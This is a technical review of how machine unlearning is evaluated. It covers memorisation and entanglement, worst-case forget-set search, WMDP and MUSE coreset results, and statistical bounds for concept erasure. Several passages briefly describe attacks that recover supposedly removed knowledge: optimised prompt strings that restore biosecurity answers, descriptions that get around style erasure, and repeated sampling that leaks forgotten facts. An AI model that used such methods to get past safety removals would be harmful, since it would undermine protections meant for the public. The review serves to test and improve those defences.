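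(1 − 0.766) × 1 × (1 − 0.014) ≈ 0.23

| | Low memorisation | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference's accuracy on the forget set | 99.7% | 73.6% | 23.4% |
| ToW: original model, no unlearning | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 |
| ToW: gradient ascent | 0.938 | 0.738 | 0.325 |
| ToW: further training on the retain set only | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| ToW: SCRUB | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.780 |
| ToW: random relabelling | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 |
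| ToW: SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 |

On the low-memorisation set, the original model already almost matches the reference, and most methods make the match slightly worse. On the high-memorisation set, the original model is far from the reference, and most methods close only part of the gap.

SalUn and random relabelling do best on the highly memorised photographs because they lower accuracy sharply, which is the right result for that set. On the low-memorisation set, SalUn cuts accuracy to 81.3%, when it should have stayed near 99.7%. Zhao and colleagues describe this reversed pattern as a general trait of methods that assign wrong labels, but it doesn't appear in their CIFAR-100 results, where SalUn's score falls from 0.964 to 0.538 as memorisation rises, and random relabelling's falls from 0.770 to 0.409.

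### How closely the forget set resembles the retain set

Zhao and colleagues measure resemblance, which they call entanglement, on the activations just before the model's final layer. If V is the average squared distance of a group's photographs from the group's own centre, and C is the squared distance of that centre from the centre of all the training photographs, then

entanglement = (V_retain + V_forget) / (½ × (C_retain + C_forget))

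The entanglement score is high when two widely spread groups have nearly the same centre. To get forget sets with different scores, Zhao and colleagues sorted the photographs by their distance from the overall centre. The 3,000 farthest photographs scored 310, and two sets from nearer the centre scored 1,077 and 1,612.

Every method did worse on the most entangled of these sets than on the least entangled. The score for random relabelling fell from 0.767 to 0.443 and SalUn's from 0.783 to 0.618, while the score for further training on the retain set fell only from 0.952 to 0.908. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if the model represents a forgotten cat image and a retained one similarly, teaching it to call the first a frog will make it call the second a frog too. This is plausible, but the experiment supports it less strongly than it appears to.

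Average memorisation rose from 0.084 to 0.390 as entanglement increased. The original model's score also fell, from 0.944 to 0.759, even though it had undergone no unlearning that could have disturbed neighbouring photographs. At least part of the decline must therefore come from the reference making more mistakes on the third set.

The entanglement scores are also low. By the formula, a random 3,000 of the 45,000 training photographs would typically have an entanglement of about 13,000, eight times that of the "high" set. The low-memorisation set had an entanglement of 21,134, and SCRUB still scored 0.988 on it, so high entanglement evidently doesn't make a set hard for every method. Separating the effects of entanglement and memorisation would require varying entanglement while keeping memorisation fixed. Zhao and colleagues leave the interaction between the two to future work.

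### Using and testing the two factors

Zhao and colleagues also used memorisation to choose the unlearning method. They made a forget set with 1,000 photographs each of low, medium and high memorisation. They left the low group alone, applied further training for the medium group, and then used SalUn for the high group. This scored 0.965, compared with 0.849 for the best single method on the whole set. Splitting the set into random thirds instead made further training worse (0.712).

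The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because they chose the method for each group using results on very similar photographs. Someone who asked for a deletion may also object that the developer did nothing about a third of the records, even if the model's predictions are what they would have been without those records.

By Zhao and colleagues' timings for CIFAR-10, calculating memorisation scores takes about 950 times as much computation as retraining the model once. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) lists this heavy computation as a limitation. However, Zhao and colleagues also tested a faster substitute, the model's average confidence in the right label over the course of training. It has a rank correlation of −0.80 with the memorisation score and takes about 17% of the computation of one retraining, so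 a benchmark developer could use it to sort a whole dataset by difficulty.

Later studies mostly support the memorisation finding. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested methods on forget sets at different levels of memorisation and, like Zhao and colleagues, found that more memorised examples were harder to unlearn. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) seems to contradict this. In one experiment, it added noise to 50 training examples, which made the model memorise them more strongly, and then tried to unlearn half of them. The error on the forget set rose faster when there was more noise, so the paper concludes that memorisation makes unlearning easier.

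The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Memorisation of an example is fragile, so a few steps of gradient ascent can quickly raise the model's error on it. But the model also has to match one retrained without the example, and its error may end up lower or higher than the retrained model's.

A more direct test of entanglement is to forget one class and check the classes most closely related to it. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) removed "aquarium fish" from a CIFAR-100 classifier. Methods including SalUn and SSD reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to a very low level, but they also reduced accuracy on the retained photographs, particularly those most closely related to the forget set. Asif and Amiri report a similar problem in language models, where gradient ascent and GradDiff do disproportionately more damage to the model's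 other abilities as examples get harder to unlearn. They attribute this to overlap between the gradients for the forget set and the retain set.

Some signs of difficulty, such as how many steps it takes to forget an example, are visible only after unlearning has run. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* predicts difficulty in advance from the model's internal mechanisms. It groups Zhao and colleagues' factors with the signs that are visible only afterwards. This seems unfair, since measuring memorisation or entanglement doesn't require an unlearning run.

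### Searching for a worst-case forget set

Fan and colleagues used an optimisation program to search for the forget set that is hardest to unlearn, without specifying in advance what makes examples difficult.

The search has two levels. Let w_i be 1 if example i is in the forget set and 0 if it isn't, and let ℓ_i(θ) be the error of a model with weights θ on that example. The lower level does the unlearning, by reducing error on the retained examples and increasing it on the others:

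θ(w) = the θ that minimises Σ [(1 − w_i) × ℓ_i(θ) − w_i × ℓ_i(θ)]

The upper level chooses m examples on which the unlearned model still has a low error:

choose w to minimise Σ w_i × ℓ_i(θ(w)) + γ × Σ w_i², with Σ w_i = m

The term with γ (γ = 0.0001 in the experiments) keeps the search stable. During the search, each w_i can take any value between 0 and 1. The m examples with the highest values at the end become the forget set.

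The expensive part is working out how the unlearned model θ(w) would change if w changed slightly. An exact calculation involves second derivatives for a network with millions of weights. Fan and colleagues avoid this by using only the sign of each gradient in the lower level:

new weight = old weight − β × sign(gradient)

Every weight then moves up or down by exactly β, however large or small its gradient is. A tiny change in w changes the gradients a little but almost never flips a sign, so the model takes exactly the same steps and ends up with the same weights. The derivative of θ(w) is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the slope for each example reduces to

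ℓ_i(θ(w)) + 2γ × w_i

The program can get this from the example's current error. But the shortcut ignores how the choice of examples affects the unlearned model, which is the effect the two levels were meant to capture. The search then keeps moving towards the examples that the current model predicts best, so it may well end up with very ordinary ones.

In one example round, the search must choose two of four imaginary photographs. It starts with the first cat and the odd truck. The step size is 0.5, and the example omits the tiny γ term.

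| Photograph | Starting w | Error after unlearning | w − 0.5 × error | New w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 1 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Another ordinary cat | 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary truck | 0 | 0.3 | −0.15 | 0.35 |
| Truck photographed from an odd angle | 1 | 2.6 | −0.30 | 0.20 |

The lower level barely forgot the first cat, because the model was still training on the other cat. It forgot the odd truck easily. The values in the fourth column should add up to 2 but add up to only 0.40, so the program adds the same amount, here 0.5, to each and lowers any result above 1 to 1. This brings the total to 2. The two cats now have the highest values, and the odd truck has dropped out.

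Fan and colleagues ran 20 such rounds with a much smaller step size, 0.001, and up to ten passes of lower-level training in each.

### Results with a tenth of CIFAR-10

Fan and colleagues then compared nine unlearning methods on random and worst-case sets. They also reversed the upper-level objective to find an "easiest-case" set of examples on which the unlearned model has a high error.

The table gives each method's average gap from the retrained reference, in percentage points. The gap is the mean of four differences: error on the forget set, the membership inference result, accuracy on the retained photographs and accuracy on the test photographs. CF-k continues training on the retain set but changes only the last k layers of the model, and here k is 1.

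| | Random set | Worst-case set | Easiest-case set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference's error on the forget set | 5.28% | 0.00% | 43.18% |
| Gap: CF-k | 4.36 | 0.08 | 27.24 |
| Gap: SCRUB | 9.91 | 0.82 | not reported |
| Gap: further training on the retain set only | 2.00 | 1.37 | 9.10 |
| Gap: sparsity | 2.31 | 1.72 | 10.48 |
| Gap: SalUn | 1.89 | 24.51 | 11.94 |
| Gap: random relabelling | 4.38 | 24.88 | 11.40 |
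| Gap: boundary shrinking | 6.84 | 37.22 | 16.94 |

SalUn has the smallest gap on random sets and one of the largest on worst-case sets, but nearly all the increase comes from the membership inference test. The test classed 96.43% of the forgotten photographs as unseen by the SalUn model and none as unseen by the reference model, although the reference model was not trained on them. Without membership inference, SalUn's average gap falls from 1.42 on random sets to 0.54 on worst-case sets.

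The SalUn model therefore gives the right labels, but probably with unusually low confidence. This is still a failure for a privacy request, but a much narrower failure than the jump from 1.89 to 24.51 suggests. Boundary shrinking damaged general performance far more, with test accuracy of 72% compared with 95% for the reference.

SCRUB's apparent improvement comes mostly from the absence of the collapses that occurred on random sets.

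Fan and colleagues also argue that worst-case sets give steadier results than random ones. This is true of the reference, because its error on worst-case sets is always zero. But for all four methods that assign wrong labels, forget-set error varied more with worst-case sets than with random ones. For boundary shrinking, the standard deviation rose from 1.42 to 6.39 points.

### When a method that changes nothing gets a nearly perfect score

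On random sets, the CF-k model gets only 0.02% of the removed photographs wrong, compared with 5.28% for the reference, so it has forgotten almost nothing. It also forgets almost nothing on the worst-case set, but there it scores best of all the methods, because the reference makes no errors on this set and a model that still remembers every photograph matches it. Returning the original model unchanged would presumably score about as well.

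The search found redundant photographs. It could collect up to 34% of CIFAR-10's training data before the reference made any mistakes on the collected photographs. When Fan and colleagues trained models without a worst-case set, accuracy was about as good as with leading methods for choosing efficient training data. For CIFAR-100, removing the worst-case 5% or 10% even made the model slightly better than training on everything. On a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair, the worst-case set consisted largely of blond women, who are easy cases because most blond people in that collection are women.

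Worst-case sets are therefore good for detecting methods that forget too aggressively. They can't detect a method that fails to forget, but the easiest-case sets can. The reference gets 43.18% of those photographs wrong and the CF-k model only 0.10%, the largest gap in that column.

This is also why the two studies seem to disagree about difficulty. Fan and colleagues' worst-case set closely resembles Zhao and colleagues' low-memorisation set, on which the original model already scores 0.988. Fan and colleagues call a set hard if the model still recognises its examples after unlearning, whereas Zhao and colleagues call it hard if the original model must change a lot to match a retrained one. The second definition seems more useful for testing a method, because it identifies sets on which the method must change the model to succeed. But a benchmark should include both kinds of set, since aggressive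 methods can look good when tested only on highly memorised examples. It should also include the original model's score, which would have made CF-k's 0.08 much harder to misread.

Fan and colleagues remark that retraining can't make a model forget these sets, and that this calls for re-evaluating retraining as the definition of "exact" unlearning. I don't think deletion requests call for that, because the retrained model was never trained on the photographs, whatever it predicts about them. The remark is more persuasive for requests to remove a concept.

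The search was more informative when used to choose whole classes. Fan and colleagues used it to pick a tenth of ImageNet's classes, then removed 90% of the photographs in each. The reference model's error on the removed photographs was 45.92%, against 72.92% for random classes. Further training on the retain set gave 36.40% and random relabelling gave 99.89%, so the test could detect both too little forgetting and too much.

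### The same search with prompts

Fan and colleagues also ran the search on an image generator, using 100 prompts from UnlearnCanvas that combined ten objects with ten styles, such as a painting of horses in Van Gogh's style. The search chose 10 of them to unlearn with ESD. Its upper level looked for prompts on which the unlearned model's noise predictions stayed closest to the original model's.

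The only evidence is example images. After unlearning the worst-case prompts, the model still draws what they ask for, but after unlearning a random set, it no longer draws the sample prompt accurately. Fan and colleagues give no residual rate and don't count how many of the ten prompts still worked. UnlearnCanvas has classifiers for its styles and objects, so a numerical test would have been fairly easy.

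The eight worst-case prompts illustrated in the appendix cover only three styles (Van Gogh, Winter and Rust) and four objects. Eight random prompts would typically cover about six styles. Perhaps ESD has trouble with those three styles in particular. If so, a list of resistant styles would be more useful than a list of resistant prompts.

In principle, a worst-case search makes more sense here than for photographs, because a method that changes nothing can't score well when the request is to stop the model from drawing something. But this search selects what to forget, while a tester checking a particular request needs to search for the hardest test prompts for that target.

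### When a random 5% works as well as the full set

For some language-model benchmarks, the choice of examples hardly seems to matter. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* compared full forget sets with small random subsets. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that gives about the same result as the whole. The table shows Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%. The last column shows the mean and standard deviation over five draws.

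| Field and method | Before unlearning | Full forget set | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, RMU | 64.7% | 30.5% | 28.0 ± 1.8% |
| Biosecurity, NPO | 64.7% | 25.9% | 27.5 ± 1.2% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 44.5% | 26.4% | 26.7 ± 0.8% |
| Cybersecurity, NPO | 44.5% | 31.8% | 32.8 ± 4.2% |

The model also retained its general knowledge about equally well. On MUSE, small random subsets were likewise about as effective as the full sets at stopping models from reciting the Harry Potter books and news articles.

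The small sets need many more training passes. RMU normally makes one pass through the biosecurity documents, but with a random 1% of them it needed more than 70 passes to get a comparable result. So the result of 28.0% against 30.5% is not evidence that less data is better.

Choosing the 5% by difficulty instead of at random made little difference. With RMU on biosecurity, documents with large gradients gave 27.4%, documents picked by their distance from the centre of a cluster gave 26.2%, and the most strongly memorised documents gave 30.5%. Given the variation between random draws, none of these is clearly better or worse than random selection.

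The paper attributes most of the unlearning to a small number of keywords. A language model picked out the words most relevant to biosecurity in each subset, and RMU was run for 300 passes on those words alone. This produced most of the reduction in accuracy. When given a passage about drug-resistant bacteria to continue, the resulting model wrote nonsense, as did the models unlearned on full documents.

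This fits RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on whatever text it receives. If the same technical terms appear throughout the collection, almost any 5% of it will contain enough of them to scramble the topic. The experiment shows that keywords are nearly sufficient, but not that they are why small subsets work. To show that, it would also help to test the same number of ordinary words from the same documents.

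This finding is compatible with the unstable results elsewhere on random forget sets. On WMDP, as in the *GRACE* comparison, every selection is used for the same unlearning request. Successful runs all end up close to 25%, but NPO's cybersecurity results still vary by about 4 points between draws.

The effect probably wouldn't extend to a list of separate facts. When Kim and colleagues made a model forget five facts about each invented author, it retained much of the rest of the facts about them, presumably because an author's birthplace and book titles have few words in common. Making a model forget a random 5% of such a list would leave most of the facts intact.

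A low score on WMDP's questions also doesn't show whether the knowledge can be recovered. An attack that adds an optimised string of text to the prompt raised accuracy on biosecurity from 30.5% to 52.3% for the model unlearned on the full set, and from 28.0% to 48.7% for the 5% version, so the two were about equally vulnerable. Further training on unrelated data, however, sometimes restored more biosecurity knowledge to models unlearned on small subsets than to the one unlearned on the full set. This happened when the researchers fine-tuned the NPO models on up to 600 school mathematics problems.

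## How many prompts support a claim of forgetting

Suppose a tester has one finished model, so differences between forget sets and training runs no longer matter. The tester generates one output from each of 50 prompts and never sees the target concept. The measured residual rate is zero, but the true rate on prompts of this kind could still be several per cent.

### No failures in n prompts

If the true rate is r and the prompts are independent, the chance of n clean outputs in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

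(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 50 prompts, the exact limit is 5.8% and the approximation gives 6%. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people and warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no events were observed.

The usual standard error, √(r × (1 − r) / n), doesn't work here, because it is zero when there are no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against normal approximations of this kind for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Exact binomial limits work for any number of failures:

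| Prompts | 95% upper limit, no failures | 95% upper limit, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.05% |

Several papers on removing Van Gogh's style used 20 or 50 prompts. A model that still produces his style about one time in seven could get a perfect score on 20 prompts.

The 5.8% limit applies to the images that the detector flags. If the detector misses 43% of the images that show the concept, as NudeNet did, the limit for images that actually show it is about 10%. Like any residual rate, the limit also needs to be compared with the original model's rate. If the original rate was 20%, a limit of 5.8% is 29% of it.

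A tester who wants to claim a failure rate below 1% needs at least 299 prompts, with no failures. Running many more than this minimum is worthwhile, because a model with a true rate of 0.5%, for which the claim is correct, would produce no failures in 299 prompts only 22% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, up to 12 failures still support the claim, and the same model would pass 79% of the time.

All of these limits cover only the distribution that the prompts came from. Suppose 600 clean prompts all contain Van Gogh's name, and 10% of real requests describe his style without naming him. The limit for all requests is then

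0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 10.5%

because the test provides no evidence about the other 10%. Even a million more prompts with his name would only bring this down to 10%.

The same restriction applies to repeated outputs from one prompt. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) sampled many answers to each question about Harry Potter from a model that was supposed to have forgotten the books. For each question separately, they calculated the exact binomial upper limit on how often the model leaked. The model seemed to have forgotten the books when it always chose its most likely next token, but with sampled answers the upper limit exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. The model may have leaked less often than that, since at 95% confidence even 28 clean answers would leave a limit above 10%. Scholten and colleagues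 acknowledge that their limits apply only to fixed inputs.

### A certified upper limit

Mansi and colleagues tried to cover more than a fixed list in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They start with about 600 prompts per concept and make many small variations on each prompt's numerical encoding. One classifier checks whether each encoding still contains the concept, and another checks the images that the model generates. They estimate four proportions:

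- the share of encodings in which the text classifier doesn't find the concept
- the text classifier's error rate
- the share of images from the remaining encodings in which the image classifier finds the concept
- the image classifier's error rate

Each estimate gets a margin from the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent samples,

Pr[true proportion − measured proportion ≥ ε] ≤ e^(−2nε²)

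If δ is the risk that the tester accepts for that margin, the required sample size is

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For the two text proportions, Mansi and colleagues chose a margin of 0.5 points and a risk of 0.1%. For the two image proportions, they chose 1.5 points and 0.4%:

ln(1,000) / (2 × 0.005²) ≈ 138,156 text samples

ln(250) / (2 × 0.015²) ≈ 12,270 images

The four risks add up to 1%, so all four margins hold together with at least 99% confidence.

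Hoeffding's inequality is convenient because it works for any true rate, but its limit is looser than necessary when the rate is low. If none of 12,270 independent images showed the concept, Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper limit of 1.5%, while the exact binomial limit at the same confidence would be 0.045%. The binomial limit is the better choice when a tester expects few failures.

The final bound is the sum of the four measured proportions and their margins. Mansi and colleagues work through the calculation for violence on SDXL-Turbo before any unlearning:

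| Part of the bound | Points |
|---|---|
| Encodings in which the text classifier didn't find the concept | 26.8 |
| Images in which the image classifier found violence | 15.8 |
| Text classifier's error rate | 13.4 |
| Image classifier's error rate | 13.7 |
| Two sampling margins for text | 1.0 |
| Two sampling margins for images | 3.0 |
| Total | 73.7 |

With 99% confidence, the chance that an image from the sampled region shows violence is at most 73.7%. Sampling error contributes only 4 points, so even unlimited samples would leave the bound at 69.7%. Better classifiers would lower it much more. The largest contribution comes from counting every encoding that the text classifier didn't confirm as if it had produced violence, which keeps the bound valid but makes it very loose.

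The proof also assumes that the image classifier's measured error rate holds for the images under test. That is doubtful if unlearning distorts how the concept looks.

### Six methods and three kinds of concept

Mansi and colleagues calculated bounds for six unlearning methods on two image generators, SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo. The concepts were ten artists' styles and other styles, three kinds of unsafe content (hate, sexual content and violence) and ten celebrities. They compared each bound with the success rates of automated searches for prompts that still produce the concept. The table gives the averages for SD-Turbo, with the highest rate from any search. CoGFD is a method for removing combinations of concepts.

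| Method | Styles: highest measured | Styles: bound | Unsafe: highest measured | Unsafe: bound | Celebrities: highest measured | Celebrities: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 38.4% | 39.5% | 27.9% | 28.9% | 6.9% | 10.5% |
| ESD | 60.0% | 63.7% | 19.4% | 20.8% | 40.0% | 55.2% |
| MACE | 50.2% | 42.7% | 25.0% | 21.9% | 15.0% | 53.6% |
| SSD | 38.3% | 54.6% | 46.7% | 71.1% | 13.3% | 65.2% |
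| UCE | 2.5% | 5.1% | 48.3% | 49.2% | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| CoGFD | 5.4% | 8.2% | 18.9% | 19.5% | 8.6% | 9.5% |

Across both generators, the bound exceeded every measured rate in 32 of 36 cases. Three of the four exceptions involved MACE, and the fourth involved CoGFD.

This is weaker support for the method than it sounds, because even a bound of 100% would have exceeded the measured rate in all 36 cases. The bound also concerns the average over a region, while the search looks for the prompts most likely to fail. A model could meet a 5% bound and still show the concept every time in a twentieth of that region. The results therefore neither refute the theorem in the four exceptions nor confirm it in the other 32 cases. The measured rates also keep rising as the search for failures lengthens.

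Some of the published bounds are also hard to reconcile with the formula. On SD-Turbo, the reported accuracy was 94.2% for the text classifier and 93.1% for the image classifier. Their errors add up to 12.7 points, and the 4 points for sampling bring the minimum bound to 16.7%. Five of the 18 bounds in the table are lower, including 5.1% for UCE on styles. Either the classifiers were far more accurate for those concepts, or the published bounds leave out part of the sum.

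### When many samples share a prompt

The 12,270 images come from only 600 prompts, about 20 images per prompt. For text, there are about 230 variations per prompt. Mansi and colleagues argue that reusing prompts is valid because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples but not distinct prompts, and they draw a new variation and new image noise for each sample.

The argument is correct for the average over those 600 prompts and their neighbourhoods, but not for the rate on new prompts, because images that share a prompt also share whatever makes it easy or hard. In the extreme case, where a model always shows the concept on some prompts and never on others, a second image from the same prompt would add no information and the effective sample size would be 600.

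Survey statisticians measure this loss by the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, applies to repeated model outputs. With m outputs per prompt and a correlation ρ between outputs from the same prompt,

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

effective sample size = number of outputs / design effect

For the images, m = 12,270 / 600 ≈ 20.5. At a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is about 2.9, and the 12,270 images carry as much information as about 4,200 independent ones. Putting the effective sample size into Hoeffding's formula gives an approximate margin:

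| Correlation within a prompt | Effective images | Margin (points) | Effective text samples | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,270 | 1.5 | 138,156 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 4,200 | 2.6 | 5,800 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 1,800 | 3.9 | 2,000 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 600 | 6.8 | 600 | 7.6 |

Even a small correlation removes most of the benefit of the huge text sample. A correlation of 0.1 for all four proportions raises the combined margin from 4 points to about 10.

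The last row gives a rigorous bound for any correlation between results from the same prompt, provided that the 600 prompts are sampled independently. Each prompt's average lies between 0 and 1, so a tester can apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 600 averages.

A correlation of 0.1 may well be too low. For outcomes that are either pass or fail,

ρ = Pr[next output fails, if one failed] − Pr[next output fails, if one passed]

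By my calculation, Komaei Koma and colleagues' nudity experiment with different seeds implies correlations of about 0.24 for UCE, 0.27 for Receler, 0.29 for MACE and 0.41 for ESD. These figures come from one concept and ordinary prompts, so the correlation in the certification study could differ.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, show that the right width for an interval depends on whether it covers new problems or only the ones tested. They ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between runs of the same problem. An interval that treats a model's 495 runs as independent was typically about half the correct width for new problems. For the same 99 problems, it was about twice the correct width, because it includes lasting differences in difficulty as if they were random noise.

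Related prompts cause the same problem even when no prompt appears twice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, compared with 1.62 after grouping the translations of each question. Moon and colleagues' 5,000 translated prompts, which come from 1,000 English ones, need the same correction.

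### Prompts outside the sampled region

The certified bound doesn't cover prompts that the sampling can't reach, even after correcting for correlation. Mansi and colleagues attribute their exceptions to strings with almost no readable meaning, which their variations may miss. They consider such strings unrealistic, which is reasonable for casual users but not for someone deliberately trying to get around the removal.

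Readable prompts may also fall outside the region. For celebrities, the 600 prompts are a language model's variations on "An image of" followed by the name. For styles, they are paraphrases of UnlearnCanvas's template. The method then varies each prompt's encoding along a single direction. Nobody has shown that this covers descriptions that omit the name, which often got around MACE in Wei and colleagues' tests.

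A tester can check this by applying the bound to one kind of prompt and measuring the failure rate on another. If prompts without the concept's name fail more often than the bound allows, the tester has to limit the claim to prompts with the name.

### Dividing a budget between prompts and outputs

Published tests differ widely in how many prompts they use and how many images they generate from each. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) tests the removal of an object with 200 images from one prompt, "a photo of the" followed by the object's name. If none of the 200 showed the object, the upper limit on how often it appears would be 1.5%, but only for that prompt. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) uses five templates with 30 seeds each and counts them as 150 prompts. If outputs from the same template have a correlation of 0.25, those 150 provide about as much information as 18 independent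 prompts, and five templates are too few to estimate the correlation well.

With N prompts and R outputs from each, the variance of the average is

(V_between + V_within / R) / N

V_between is the variance of the failure rate from prompt to prompt, and V_within is the average variance among outputs from one prompt. As with repeated unlearning runs on one trained model, generating more outputs per prompt reduces only the V_within term. If the total number of outputs is fixed and adding prompts takes no extra work, it is therefore best to generate one output per prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this result for a similar average.

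The table divides 1,200 images in four ways, assuming a residual rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.25.

| Prompts | Images from each | Effective sample size | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 | ± 1.7 |
| 600 | 2 | 960 | ± 1.9 |
| 300 | 4 | 686 | ± 2.2 |
| 60 | 20 | 209 | ± 4.1 |

The tester needs at least two images per prompt to estimate the correlation between images from the same prompt, and using two instead of one reduces precision only slightly. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per item.

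Good prompts aren't always free, since someone may have to write them and check that they trigger the original model. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of outputs per prompt, which has the same form as Lanyon and colleagues' rule for unlearning runs per model:

R = √((V_within / V_between) × (cost of a prompt / cost of an output))

At a correlation of 0.25, the ratio of the variances is 3. If a prompt costs as much as generating and judging one image, the formula gives 1.7, or about two images per prompt. If a person has to write each prompt, and that costs twelve times as much as an image, the formula gives six.

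Saha and colleagues had already used every combination in their template, so instead of adding prompts they generated four images from each one. The repeated images make the result for that list of prompts more precise and show whether a prompt fails consistently.

For language models, the tester can also vary the wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divided a fixed budget among questions, wordings and repeated answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to use all the available questions before adding new wordings. A test of forgetting should probably also cover more facts before adding wordings, but wording may matter more after unlearning because some methods suppress particular phrasings.

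Sampling many answers to each question makes sense if the concern is a user who keeps trying. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 answers to each TOFU question and estimated how often at least one of k answers would reveal the fact.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| After NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
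| Retrained reference | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

The retrained reference, which never saw the facts, also reaches 62.2%, presumably through lucky guesses and mistakes by the automatic judge. This makes the rise, on its own, weak evidence for Reisizadeh and colleagues' interpretation that current methods don't truly forget. The gap between NPO and the reference is better evidence against NPO. It grows from 3.7 points with one answer to 12.3 with 128.

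No one could have predicted these figures from the average over single answers. If every question had a 20.6% chance of a leak on each try, practically all of them would leak within 128 answers, but about a quarter didn't. A tester concerned with persistent users therefore needs many outputs from each prompt, and the same number from the reference model.
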